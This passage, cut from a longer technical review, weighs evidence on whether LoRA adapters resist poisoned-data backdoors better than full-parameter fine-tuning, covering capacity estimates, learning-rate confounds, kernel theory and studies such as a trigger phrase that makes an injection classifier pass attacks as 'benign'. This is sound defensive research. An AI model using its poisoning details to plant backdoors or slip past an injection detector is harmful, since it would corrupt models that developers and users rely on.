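The estimate of one bit per pair covers only the labels, but Fu and colleagues' brand attacks also added new text in the rewritten responses. Thinking Machines estimate that memorizing typical training text takes at most about one bit per token. At that rate, 8,000 rewritten responses of 100 tokens would take up to 800,000 bits, or 1% of the capacity of an adapter that can store 80 million bits.

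Learning clean text takes more capacity. SFT on 160,000 responses of 200 tokens each involves 32 million tokens, and so up to 32 million bits. That fits in the 80-million-bit adapter but not in the attention-only adapter from the last row of the table. SFT and preference tuning could therefore compete for capacity when a small adapter goes through one and then the other. However, a model would need all 32 million bits only to memorize every response word for word, and it can learn the task with far less.

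How much a model absorbs under DPO is harder to estimate. Each step changes the probabilities of the tokens in both responses, so the weights could absorb much more than one bit per pair. Tan and colleagues measured SFT and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt, but not DPO. At equal accuracy on three-digit addition, SFT stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples as GRPO did. When the researchers hid two-digit secrets in some of the training answers, SFT stored 92% of the secrets' bits. GRPO stored none, because the model almost never produced a secret by chance and so could not earn a reward for it.

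The capacity figures also describe what an adapter can hold after very long training. Tan and colleagues trained the tiny model's adapters for up to 256,000 steps, with 512 sequences in each batch, and measured capacity was 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 steps. Preference poisoning experiments usually stop after one to five passes through the data. A pretrained model also starts with learned predictions that fine-tuning has to undo. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed an average of 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence that contained only 704 bits of information.

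A poor learning rate can prevent an adapter from storing anything. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an attention-only adapter stored 0.53 bits per parameter at a learning rate of 10⁻³ and nothing at 3 × 10⁻³. A feed-forward adapter of nearly the same size stored about 2.3 bits per parameter at both rates. An adapter with enough capacity for a backdoor can therefore still fail to learn it if the learning rate is poorly chosen.

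### How the two methods compare on clean tasks

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that LoRA learns less than full-parameter training. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics with both methods, using LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They ran continued pretraining on billions of tokens of raw text and SFT on question-and-answer sets. They put adapters on every matrix and tuned the learning rate for each method. They tested coding with HumanEval, which asks for short Python programs, and mathematics with GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems.

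| Training | Tokens in dataset | Test | LoRA, rank 256 | Full-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, code | 20 billion | HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Continued pretraining, math | 14.7 billion | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| SFT, code | 73 million | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| SFT, math | 103 million | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |

The capacity estimates are fairly consistent with the pretraining results. A rank-256 adapter on this model has about 640 million parameters, which can store 1.3 to 2.2 billion bits at 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter. At one bit per token, 20 billion tokens of code contain about ten times that much information. The SFT datasets fit easily within the adapter's capacity, and on them rank 256 roughly matched full-parameter training.

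Lower ranks did worse than these estimates would predict. In SFT on code, rank 16 reached 35.8% after four epochs and rank 64 reached 41.7%, though the 73 million tokens should just about fit in a rank-16 adapter. So a dataset may be hard to learn at low rank even when it should fit. On a broad mixture of conversations and other tasks, which is closer to ordinary post-training, Biderman and colleagues found that even the lower ranks matched full-parameter training.

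They also found that the full-parameter updates had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than that of a typical adapter. This is the rank of the solution that full-parameter training found, and a low-rank solution to the same task may also exist. They acknowledge that they measured the rank only for continued pretraining.

Thinking Machines ran a broader comparison in 2025, on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, with a separate learning rate search for each condition. They measured loss, which shows small differences that a pass-or-fail test can miss. On two post-training datasets, high-rank LoRA followed nearly the same learning curve as full-parameter training. Lower-rank LoRA followed it at first but then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. They report that the two methods perform alike as long as the adapter covers all the layers, especially the feed-forward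 ones, and the dataset doesn't exceed the adapter's capacity.

Adapter placement mattered even when adapters were about the same size. On Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters with 250 million parameters did worse than feed-forward adapters with 240 million, and adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones did not help further. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern with random sequences, with feed-forward adapters storing about 50% more per parameter on the tiny model. Fu and colleagues therefore probably lost little by adapting only the feed-forward matrices.

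On a 10,000-example subset of reasoning data, larger batches also widened the gap between LoRA's loss and the lower loss of full-parameter training, and a higher rank did not help. Both methods did best with small batches, so experimenters can mostly avoid the problem by using them, but a comparison run only at a large batch size would put LoRA at a disadvantage.

In reinforcement learning on math problems, even rank-1 LoRA matched full-parameter training. Thinking Machines explain this with a calculation similar to the one for flipped labels. They trained on about 10,000 problems, with 32 sampled answers each. If the reward for each answer provides one bit, the whole run provides about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. Their algorithm was simpler than PPO and rewarded correct answers, with no learned reward model to poison. The result makes it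 less likely that adapter size limits PPO, but it is little evidence of whether a rare trigger survives PPO training.

Newer work mostly supports the view that LoRA can match full-parameter training when the experimenter tunes both methods. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained two 400-million-parameter models to label prompts as safe or unsafe. They used rank-16 adapters on every linear matrix, about 29,000 training prompts and up to 15 random seeds per condition. At learning rates chosen in advance, full-parameter training led by 2 to 3 percentage points. When they used the same search to choose learning rates for both methods on one model, the gap shrank to within a margin they had fixed beforehand. They did not repeat the search for the other model, a decoder, which is the type chatbots use.

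### Twenty-five poisoned examples at three ranks

The rank experiment in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the capacity figures. Lelle, who mainly wanted to detect poisoned adapters, used supervised training to teach Qwen 2.5 1.5B to classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to hijack a model with instructions hidden in its input. The training data included 546 clean examples, each with a one-word answer. The poisoned examples were injections that began with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labeled "benign". Attack success is the share of 60 test injections containing the phrase that the model fails to flag.

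| Rank | Poisoned examples | Runs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 | 3 | 52.8% |
| 16 | 10 | 1 | 1.7% |
| 16 | 15 | 3 | 31.1% |
| 16 | 19 | 3 | 56.1% |
| 16 | 24 | 3 | 93.9% |
| 16 | 25 | 1 | 100% |
| 32 | 25 | 3 | 100% |

With 25 poisoned examples, the backdoor was reliable at ranks 16 and 32 but worked only about half the time at rank 8. Clean accuracy stayed near 96% at all three ranks. The rank-16 figure for 25 examples seems to rest on a single run, though the three runs with 24 examples are consistent with it. At rank 8, the three runs ranged only from 51.7% to 55.0%, so the random seed is unlikely to explain the drop.

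A rank-8 adapter with 25 poisoned examples was about as vulnerable as a rank-16 adapter with 18 or 19, so halving the rank appears to have had roughly the same effect as removing six or seven poisoned examples. An attacker might be able to make up for the lower rank by adding a few more, but Lelle tested rank 8 only with 25 poisoned examples and with none.

Other experiments in the same work give context for the size of this effect. With a longer trigger made mostly of common words, 25 examples at rank 16 averaged 79.4%. On Llama 3.2 1B, three runs with the original trigger ranged from 30% to about 97%. On Qwen 2.5 7B, also at rank 16, five examples gave 58% and fifteen were enough for a reliable backdoor. All of these experiments used adapters, so the comparison stops at rank 32 and doesn't include full-parameter training.

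Lelle's rank-8 adapter had far more storage capacity than the training labels required. Tan and colleagues count 1.15 million parameters in a rank-1 adapter on every linear matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a rank-8 adapter has about 9.2 million and could hold about 18 million bits. Lelle's training set had 571 one-word labels with two possible values, which carry at most 571 bits. The adapter could have stored these labels about 30,000 times over, so Lelle's conclusion that low rank limits the capacity for a backdoor but not for the task can't be right if capacity means storage.

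Undertraining is one possible explanation. Lelle trained every adapter at the same learning rate for 200 steps of 16 examples each, which is between five and six passes through the data. The rank-8 adapter might have needed more passes to learn the exception. Another possibility is that the number of directions matters in a way that counting bits doesn't capture. The adapter has to detect injections, detect the trigger and let the trigger override the usual answer, and these functions may interfere with each other when there are few directions per matrix.

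Longer training could help tell these explanations apart. If rank 8 reached 100% after 800 steps, or at a higher learning rate, the cause would be slow learning. If it stayed near 50% at every reasonable setting, rank would be the more likely cause. Lelle kept the other settings fixed to isolate the effect of rank, but the best settings may differ between ranks, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

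It would also help to know whether the rank-8 model got the 25 poisoned training examples right. If it did but failed on new prompts, it had memorized the examples without learning the trigger. If it got them wrong, it had not finished learning.

### What sets the size of an update

Adam moves each trained number by roughly the learning rate at every step. Those numbers are the model's weights in full-parameter training and the entries of A and B in LoRA, where the total change to the weights is (α/*r*)BA. The same learning rate therefore produces updates of different sizes under the two methods. Because B starts at zero, LoRA's effective learning rate rises as B grows.

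LoRA needs a much higher learning rate than full-parameter training. Thinking Machines searched for the best rate on 14 Llama and Qwen models, and their best fit put the LoRA rate at 9.8 times the full-parameter rate. For runs under about 100 steps, preliminary evidence suggested a factor of about 15. Biderman and colleagues also found a roughly tenfold difference. Thinking Machines say they can't adequately explain why the ratio is close to ten.

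Running both methods at the same learning rate therefore handicaps at least one of them. Suppose the best rate is 10⁻⁵ for full-parameter training and 10⁻⁴ for LoRA. If an experimenter uses 10⁻⁵ for both, LoRA trains at a tenth of its best rate. This would make LoRA look resistant to poisoning, when the backdoor may be weak only because the adapter's weights have barely changed. If the experimenter uses 10⁻⁴ for both, full-parameter training runs at ten times its best rate, and the effect on the comparison is harder to predict because this may damage the model or make it overfit the poisoned examples.

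The scaling factor is less straightforward than it looks. Because dividing by *r* makes the first updates about the same size at any rank, that size depends on α times the learning rate. Fu and colleagues and Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same α, so with similar initialization their first updates differed about as much as their learning rates, by a factor of 21, despite their different values of α/*r*. (They used different optimizers, so the factor is approximate.)

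If α stayed at 16 throughout, then by the same reasoning Lelle's runs at the three ranks started learning at about the same pace, and smaller first steps don't explain the weak backdoor at rank 8. The pace can diverge later, as Thinking Machines saw with the learning curves for ranks 16 and 256. Biderman and colleagues found that at rank 256, α = 512 worked much better than 256 or 32 at every learning rate they tried, so a higher learning rate did not fully make up for a low α.

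The number of steps also matters, because many small updates can move the weights as far as one large update. If Pathmanathan and colleagues had stopped after two epochs instead of five, they might have concluded that a LoRA model resists 0.5% selected poison.

An adapter's placement determines which matrices training can change. In one of Lelle's adapters, overwriting the activations of a single type of feed-forward matrix in the middle and later layers cut the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%. Doing the same to one type of attention matrix made little difference. An attention-only adapter might learn such a backdoor more slowly at the same rank, and the experimenter could mistake the slower learning for an effect of low rank.

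In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers proposing improvements to LoRA. Of these, 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate, and only one considered learning rate, batch size and rank together. Lee and colleagues then retested nine variants against ordinary LoRA. With tuned learning rates, the best scores were mostly within 1 to 2 percentage points of each other.

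One of their comparisons shows how using a single learning rate can mislead. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts the adapter from the strongest directions of the original matrix, tends to have a lower best learning rate than LoRA. These are Gemma-3-1B's scores on math problems at rank 128 and batch size 64.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.5% | 20.7% |
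| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 19.8% | 15.5% |

PiSSA leads by more than four points at the lowest learning rate, and LoRA does at the highest. At their best rates, they are practically tied at 20.7% and 20.5%. Comparing LoRA with full-parameter training at a single setting can mislead in the same way, and the problem may be worse for poisoning. A backdoor can go from absent to reliable over a narrow range of training conditions, as it did between 10 and 25 examples in Lelle's experiment, so a modest difference in training progress could make one method appear immune.

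The best learning rate also depends on batch size. For ordinary LoRA in the same experiment, it rose from 2 × 10⁻⁴ at a batch size of 16 to 1.1 × 10⁻³ at 128. A learning rate taken from a study with a different batch size may therefore be a poor choice, even for the same model and rank.

### A matched comparison

In a matched comparison, the experimenter first tunes LoRA and full-parameter training until both learn the clean task equally well, then compares them on poisoned data. The tuning should use only clean data, because a developer who doesn't know about the attack can't tune for it. An experimenter who picks the settings with the highest attack success rate isn't measuring how the attack would affect that developer.

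For DPO, the procedure could run as follows. The experimenter trains both methods on the clean pairs over the same number of candidate learning rates, with ranges wide enough that the best rate doesn't lie at the edge. After choosing a setting for each method on held-out clean pairs, the experimenter checks that the two match, fixes the settings, adds the poison and repeats the training with several seeds. Three quantities need to match:

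- **Clean preference accuracy**, the share of held-out clean pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher implicit reward. This is the basic requirement, but it is a coarse measure. Lelle's adapters had nearly identical clean accuracy at every rank while their attack success differed by 47 points.
- **Training loss on the clean pairs**, which also reflects how firmly the model ranks each pair. Two models can rank the same 70% of pairs correctly, one by wide margins and the other barely.
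- **Divergence from the reference model**, measured as the KL divergence on clean prompts, with the same β for both methods. This shows how far training has changed the model's outputs, which neither the learning rate nor the size of the weight changes reveals directly.

Overall training loss is a poor guide to whether a model has learned the poison. Under DPO, a pair that the model hasn't learned has a loss of about 0.69. Suppose 0.5% of the pairs are poisoned, and one method lowers their loss to 0.19 while the other leaves it at 0.69. The average loss over the whole dataset then differs by only 0.0025. The experimenter should record the loss on the poisoned pairs separately and report it as a result, rather than try to match it between the two methods.

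Two models can reach the same accuracy but differ in how they have changed. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that changing α and the learning rate could strongly affect how much a model forgot while barely affecting its accuracy on the training task. LoRA usually forgot less than full-parameter training, but at some settings it forgot more. If an experimenter matches the two methods only on accuracy, either may therefore have changed the original model much more than the other.

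Sometimes preference accuracy, loss and divergence won't all match at once. If LoRA reaches the same preference accuracy as full-parameter training with less divergence, training it further to close the gap may mean its accuracy or loss no longer matches. The experimenter can instead save both models at intervals during training and plot attack success against divergence. If the two curves coincide, the methods probably differ mainly in how far they move the model. If LoRA's curve is lower at every level of divergence, that is better evidence that low rank makes the backdoor harder to learn.

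"Equally well" also needs a definition. Alderete and colleagues set a margin in advance and called the methods equivalent only if the confidence interval for the difference between them lay entirely within it. Failing to find a statistically significant difference is weaker evidence of equivalence, because a test based on two or three runs can easily miss a real difference.

The comparison should also cover several poison counts. In Lelle's experiment, ranks 16 and 32 both reached 100% with 25 poisoned examples, so that count can't show whether the higher rank was more vulnerable. Counts between 15 and 24 could reveal a difference, because the backdoor worked only part of the time in that range at rank 16.

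## The argument that low rank resists backdoors

Even with ample storage, an adapter might resist a backdoor because it can change the model's weights in only a few directions. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* They conclude that LoRA resists backdoors better than full-parameter training does but suffers more from untargeted poisoning. Their theory does not establish this conclusion, and their experiments support it fairly well for small classifiers but only weakly for a model that writes text.

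### Overlapping gradients

The theory relies on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one example changes a model's output on another. Take a model with weights θ and a single output *f*(*x*). The gradient ∇*f*(*x*) lists how much that output would change if each weight moved slightly. The kernel is the overlap, or dot product, of the gradients for two examples:

$$K(x,x') = \langle \nabla f(x), \nabla f(x') \rangle$$

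A gradient descent step on *x′* changes the output for *x* by roughly −ηχ*K*(*x*, *x′*), where η is the learning rate and χ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for *x′*. Suppose a prompt has a kernel value of 10 with itself and 8 with a second prompt. A step on the first prompt that raises its output by 1 also raises the second's by about 0.8. If the kernel value between them were zero, training on one would not change the other's output.

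A prompt and the same prompt with "marigold" at the end have very similar gradients, so training on the poisoned version also changes the model's answer to the clean version. To learn a backdoor, the model has to use the small part of the gradient that differs between the two.

If the kernel stays the same throughout training, it determines what the model learns from a given dataset, so Liang and colleagues compare two kernels instead of two training runs. Their original measure of robustness was the difference between the weight updates that clean and poisoned data produce. They explain in their conference slides that this difference is hard to compare between model structures, so they replaced it with quantities derived from the kernel.

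### One layer with and without an adapter

Suppose a layer multiplies an input *x*, a vector with *n* entries, by a matrix W. In full-parameter training, the gradient of one of the layer's outputs with respect to the corresponding row of W is *x*. The overlap between the gradients for two inputs *x* and *x′* is therefore *x*ᵀ*x′*, or *x*ᵀI*x′*, where I is the identity matrix.

With LoRA, the layer computes W₀*x* + BA*x*, if one leaves out the scaling factor as Liang and colleagues do. At the first step, A contributes nothing to the kernel, because B is still zero. The gradient with respect to a row of B is A*x*, so the overlap is (A*x*)ᵀ(A*x′*). The two kernels are:

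$$K_{\text{full}} = x^\top I\, x', \qquad K_{\text{LoRA}} = x^\top A^\top A\, x'$$

In a deep network, the later layers multiply both expressions by the same factor, since the adapter hasn't changed the model yet. The only difference at this layer is that AᵀA replaces I.

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector in one of its characteristic directions. The identity matrix has *n* eigenvalues, all equal to 1. A reduces each vector to *r* numbers, so AᵀA has only *r* nonzero eigenvalues, and the other *n* − *r* are zero. If the entries of A are random with variance σ² and *n* is much larger than *r*, the nonzero eigenvalues are all close to *n*σ².

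The standard LoRA code uses σ² = 1/(3*n*), which puts the nonzero eigenvalues near 1/3. The layers of BERT-large, a text classifier backbone, are mostly 1,024 wide, so a rank-8 adapter starts with 8 eigenvalues of about 1/3 and 1,016 of zero. In full-parameter training, all 1,024 eigenvalues are 1.

Liang and colleagues prove that the difference AᵀA − I has no positive eigenvalues as long as σ² is below 1/*n*. This means that LoRA's kernel is no larger than the full one in any direction. (Their theorem lists the eigenvalues of the difference as *n*σ² and 0, which are really those of AᵀA. The correct values are *n*σ² − 1 and −1, so the slip doesn't affect this conclusion.)

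### From a smaller kernel to a weaker backdoor

To turn the kernels into a prediction, Liang and colleagues combine each one with the gradient of the loss to form a Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes. They summarize that matrix in two numbers. The first, "information bits", is half the logarithm of the product of the matrix's nonzero eigenvalues. The second, Rényi entropy, measures how widely the eigenvalues are spread over different directions. They argue that both are lower for LoRA.

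According to the slides, fewer information bits mean a "smaller space to contain the backdoor". Untargeted poisoning, however, should do more damage at lower entropy, according to the same slides, because the model is less able to fit clean and poisoned samples together. A flexible model could memorize scattered wrong labels as exceptions and still answer everything else correctly, while a constrained one would have to compromise. A backdoor is itself an exception, so a model that fails to learn it is better off.

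The paper's formula for information bits omits a logarithm. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, but the formula adds the eigenvalues themselves. Suppose full-parameter training has eigenvalues of 2 and 0.1, and LoRA has smaller ones in both directions, 1 and 0. The printed formula gives 1.05 for full-parameter training and 0.5 for LoRA, as the argument requires. With the logarithm restored, full-parameter training gets −0.80 and LoRA gets 0, because the product leaves out LoRA's zero but includes the 0.1 from full-parameter training. So a smaller kernel does not guarantee fewer information bits as the paper defines them.

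Even if LoRA had fewer bits, that alone would not explain why the model fails to learn the backdoor rather than part of the clean task. Let *d* be the difference between a layer's input with the trigger and without it. The adapter initially receives this difference as A*d*. Because A is random, it shrinks *d* by the same factor, on average, as any direction the clean task depends on. The zero eigenvalues would hide the trigger only if *d* lay almost entirely within the directions that A maps to zero.

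A similar objection applies to the prediction about untargeted poisoning. A model too constrained to memorize scattered wrong labels might learn only the pattern that most examples share, which would make LoRA more robust to this kind of poisoning. A backdoored model also has to fit clean and poisoned samples together. Both predictions therefore depend on which examples a constrained model fails to fit, which the theory doesn't determine.

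*LoRA Security* (Liang, 2026), a short summary by the paper's first author, goes further and calls backdoors "inherently high-rank signals". That would supply the missing step if it were true in general, but Lelle's rank-16 adapters reliably learned a backdoor, and in principle even a rank-1 change can connect a trigger to the attacker's label.

Other evidence suggests that backdoors are simple for a model to learn. Wu, Zhang and colleagues used Fourier analysis in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) to compare how models learn clean and poisoned examples. They found that the backdoor had a lower frequency than the clean task, meaning that its output varies more smoothly with the input, and that models learned it faster. Frequency and rank are different properties, so this finding doesn't directly refute Liang's claim, but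 it weakens the assumption that the backdoor is more complicated than the clean task.

### The missing scaling factor

In practice, LoRA multiplies BA by α/*r*, which was 2 in the paper's experiments (α = 16, *r* = 8). The theorem omits this factor, and including it changes the result. The paper does not contain the following calculation. With the factor included, the layer computes W₀*x* + 2BA*x*, so the gradient with respect to a row of B is 2A*x*. The kernel is the inner product of two such gradients, one for each input, so it grows by a factor of 4, and each nonzero eigenvalue rises from about 1/3 to about 4/3.

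The theorem requires these eigenvalues to be below 1. They vary slightly because A is random, but at a width of 1,024 and rank 8, all eight should fall between about 1.1 and 1.6. The difference between the two kernels then has 8 positive eigenvalues, near 1/3, and 1,016 equal to −1, so LoRA's kernel is larger than the full one in a few directions and smaller in the rest. The proof that it is smaller in every direction therefore does not apply to the paper's settings.

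The paper also varies the rank without saying whether α stayed at 16. If it did, the kernel would change with rank as in this table, calculated for a layer of width 1,024. The table includes rank 16 to show where the theorem's condition begins to hold.

| Training | α/*r* | Nonzero eigenvalues | Average size | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 4 | 4 | 5.33 | 21.3 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 2 | 8 | 1.33 | 10.7 |
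| LoRA, rank 16 | 1 | 16 | 0.33 | 5.3 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 0.03 | 512 | 0.0003 | 0.2 |
| Full-parameter | none | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |

With α fixed, the sum falls as the rank rises. Liang and colleagues expect a higher rank to bring LoRA closer to full-parameter training, but under their printed formula it would take LoRA further away when inputs are spread evenly over all directions. If the experimenters instead raised α in proportion to the rank, keeping α/*r* at 2, the sum would grow to about 683 at rank 512, and LoRA would move closer to full-parameter training as the rank rose. The predicted effect of rank therefore depends on how α is set, which the theory leaves out.

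Under plain gradient descent, multiplying the kernel by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that constant. At rank 8, the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues is about 1% of the full-parameter sum, so LoRA would on average learn about 1% as fast at the same learning rate. A trainer could compensate with a higher learning rate, but this can't restore directions with an eigenvalue of zero. The case for a real effect of rank therefore has to rest on those directions.

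### Whether the kernel describes real training

Liang and colleagues cite *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) for the assumption that fine-tuning follows a fixed kernel. The original neural tangent kernel theory concerns infinitely wide networks with suitable random starting weights, where the kernel doesn't change during training. A pretrained language model has a finite width, and its starting weights are not random. Malladi and colleagues extended the theory to pretrained models and tested how well it describes them.

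Their experiments used RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. They phrased each task as a sentence with a blank for the model to fill. They counted training as kernel behavior only if it left the kernel nearly unchanged, a linear approximation recovered at least half of fine-tuning's improvement, and predictions made from the kernel alone came close to the fine-tuned model's performance. Eight of the 14 tasks met these conditions consistently.

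Replacing the fill-in-the-blank phrasing with a new output layer widened the gap between the kernel's predictions and actual fine-tuning to as much as 16 points, on tasks where it had been only 3. Malladi and colleagues' explanation is that a pretrained model that can already nearly solve the task needs only a small adjustment, and the kernel stays about the same for small adjustments.

A backdoor is unlikely to be such a small adjustment. Before poisoning, a model does not associate "marigold" with short answers, or an arbitrary phrase with the label "benign". The attacker wants a large change in the output on triggered prompts, so the approximation may be least accurate on those examples. Malladi and colleagues did not test poisoned data, so their results do not settle this.

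The same paper contains a theorem about LoRA that suggests the opposite of Liang's. If fine-tuning with plain gradient descent follows a fixed kernel, LoRA of sufficient rank has nearly the same kernel. The proof uses the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. Under this lemma, compressing a limited set of vectors into fewer dimensions with a random matrix approximately preserves the overlaps between them, provided that enough dimensions remain.

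Both theorems can be true of the same matrix. AᵀA has *n* − *r* zero eigenvalues, but the inputs in a real dataset rarely lie along those directions alone. For a single matrix at rank 8, the squared length of a projected vector typically differs from its average by about half of that average. At rank 128 the difference is about an eighth. These errors partly cancel across a whole network, because its kernel sums contributions from dozens of adapted matrices. On this reading, LoRA at a moderate rank should treat poisoned and clean examples much as full-parameter training does, once the learning rate makes up for the smaller kernel.

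Adam complicates both theorems. Early in training, Adam mostly follows the sign of each gradient entry and ignores its size, so Malladi and colleagues derived a separate kernel for it, the overlap between one example's gradient and the signs of another's. For a LoRA layer, this replaces A*x′* with the signs of its entries, so an analysis of the eigenvalues of AᵀA no longer applies. Malladi and colleagues add that this kernel describes only the early stage of training with Adam. Liang and colleagues don't name their optimizer, but Adam and its variants are the usual choice for models of this kind.

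The kernel also describes LoRA only while B remains close to zero. Once B grows, the gradient with respect to A is no longer zero, and it adds a term to the kernel that covers all *n* input directions. Training can then turn A toward a trigger that produced almost no response from A's random initial values, so the adapter may later be able to use directions that it can't use at the first step.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their theory implies that a larger initialization variance should make LoRA behave more like full-parameter training, but they found no clear relationship between the variance and robustness in their experiments on untargeted poisoning. They also say in their slides that real LoRA training does not strictly follow the kernel theory.

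### Experiments on classifiers

In their main experiments, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on six classification tasks, with five random seeds and LoRA ranks from 4 to 512. As they had predicted, LoRA was harder to backdoor than full-parameter training but lost more performance under untargeted poisoning. Some gaps between the two methods reached 30 points, too large to attribute to chance in a single training run.

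The learning rates make the cause less clear. Low-rank LoRA used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, while high-rank LoRA and full-parameter training used 3 × 10⁻⁶. The paper doesn't define "high" rank, but the learning rate drops by a factor of ten somewhere between rank 4 and rank 512, so the rank sweep can't separate the effect of rank from that of the learning rate.

A tenfold difference in learning rate between low-rank LoRA and full-parameter training is reasonable, since it is close to the ratio that Thinking Machines found between the best rates for the two methods. But high-rank LoRA ran at the full-parameter rate, so it may have been undertrained.

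A higher learning rate usually helps a model learn a backdoor, so if low-rank LoRA resisted backdoors despite running at ten times the rate, the learning rate probably doesn't explain the resistance, and a lower rate might have increased it. A high rate can also help a model absorb wrong labels, so LoRA's greater vulnerability to untargeted poisoning could come from the learning rate alone. The backdoor result is therefore more credible, although neither method's settings came from the matched comparison needed to settle the question.

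Zhu, Qin and colleagues had already shown in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) that training settings can easily produce what looks like an effect of capacity. They argued that a model trained on poisoned data first learns the patterns that most examples share and only later learns the trigger, so anything that stops training between those two stages should block the backdoor without harming performance on the clean task. They tested this on RoBERTa-base with three classification datasets and two kinds of trigger, meaningless words and unusual sentence structures.

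Cutting the number of epochs from 10 to 1 sharply lowered attack success in most cases, with little loss of accuracy. Cutting the learning rate, which ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁵ down to 5 × 10⁻⁷, had the same effect. Every weight was trainable in these runs, so the model had the same capacity throughout. One exception was the sentence-structure trigger on news articles, where the attack stayed strong, possibly because the rewritten sentences differed so much from the originals that the model learned them early.

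Zhu and colleagues also restricted capacity, much more severely than ordinary LoRA does. They generated the trainable weights for all layers from one vector with only a few entries. In one test, they applied this to another PEFT method, which inserts small layers into the model. Shrinking the vector from 32 entries to 4 cut attack success from 97.15% to 8.11%, while accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%.

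These results support Liang's general argument that a tight enough constraint can exclude a backdoor and keep the task. But Zhu and colleagues report that ordinary LoRA did not defend well under normal settings. They attribute this to LoRA limiting each matrix separately, which leaves many directions available across the whole adapter. A rank-8 adapter on 100 matrices can change each matrix in 8 directions, and a backdoor can spread over all of them. The two papers disagree about ordinary LoRA, even though both used BERT-style classifiers.

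Liang and colleagues extended their comparison to four more attacks in an appendix. This helps rule out the possibility that LoRA resists only one type of trigger, but it doesn't by itself separate the effect of rank from that of learning rate.

### A test on a generative model

All of these experiments trained classifiers, which choose among a few labels. Liang and colleagues' closest experiment to preference tuning is a supervised test on LLaMA-3.2-3B, a model that writes text. They poisoned 2% of the training data with three attacks. BadNet is named after an early backdoor triggered by a fixed pattern in the input. Sleeper Agent is named after experiments in which a short phrase, such as the current year, changed a model's behavior. VPI, or virtual prompt injection, makes a model respond to certain inputs as if the attacker had added an instruction.

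The paper doesn't give the number of test prompts, but all six attack success rates correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 99, so the table also shows those counts.

| Attack | Full-parameter | LoRA | Gap in points | Gap in prompts, if 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 90.91% (90 of 99) | 84.85% (84 of 99) | 6.06 | 6 |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.93% (92 of 99) | 88.89% (88 of 99) | 4.04 | 4 |
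| VPI | 86.87% (86 of 99) | 84.85% (84 of 99) | 2.02 | 2 |

LoRA has the lower rate each time, as predicted, but the gaps are small. The standard error of a difference shows how much it would typically vary with a new sample of test prompts. For BadNet, treating the two sets of results as independent samples, it is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9091 \times 0.0909}{99} + \frac{0.8485 \times 0.1515}{99}} \approx 0.046$$

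The gap of 6.06 percentage points has a standard error of 4.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +15 points, so the data are compatible with no difference, a slight disadvantage for LoRA, or an advantage as large as in some of the BERT experiments.

Both models probably answered the same prompts, so a paired test would be more precise. It would need the result for each prompt, because different splits can produce the same net gap of 6. If the attack succeeded on only the full-parameter model for 6 prompts and on only the LoRA model for none, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.03. If those counts were 8 and 2, the p-value is 0.11.

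All three gaps favor LoRA, which is weak additional evidence that it is less vulnerable. If the methods were equally vulnerable and the attacks independent, this would happen one time in eight. None of these calculations includes the variation between training runs, which can be much larger than the variation between prompts, as it was in Lelle's runs on Llama 3.2 1B.

The test does show that LoRA is not a practical defense at a 2% poison rate, since every attack succeeded on at least 84% of prompts with an adapter. It is weaker evidence of which method is more vulnerable, because that rate was enough to bring attack success close to its maximum with both.

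### Related results on rank

Later work on how long backdoors last complicates the idea that low rank is protective. *Watch Out for the Lifespan* (2025) studies federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. An attacker may take part for a while and then leave, after which honest participants continue training. The paper reports that a well-planted backdoor survived longer after the attacker left when LoRA's rank was lower. A low rank could make a backdoor both harder to plant and harder to remove, if it slows both learning the backdoor and unlearning it.

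*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) examines why fine-tuning a backdoored model with LoRA often leaves the backdoor in place. It attributes this mainly to LoRA's updates being too weak and pointing in unhelpful directions, and less to low rank itself. It proposes a remedy that includes rescaling the updates after training. This fits the calculation above, in which α/*r* alone could reverse the predicted effect of rank.

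Neither study repeats the experiments of Liang and colleagues. PoisonForge reports the opposite result for supervised fine-tuning of generative models, where LoRA was more vulnerable to backdoors than full-parameter training.

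## The argument that low rank concentrates the poison

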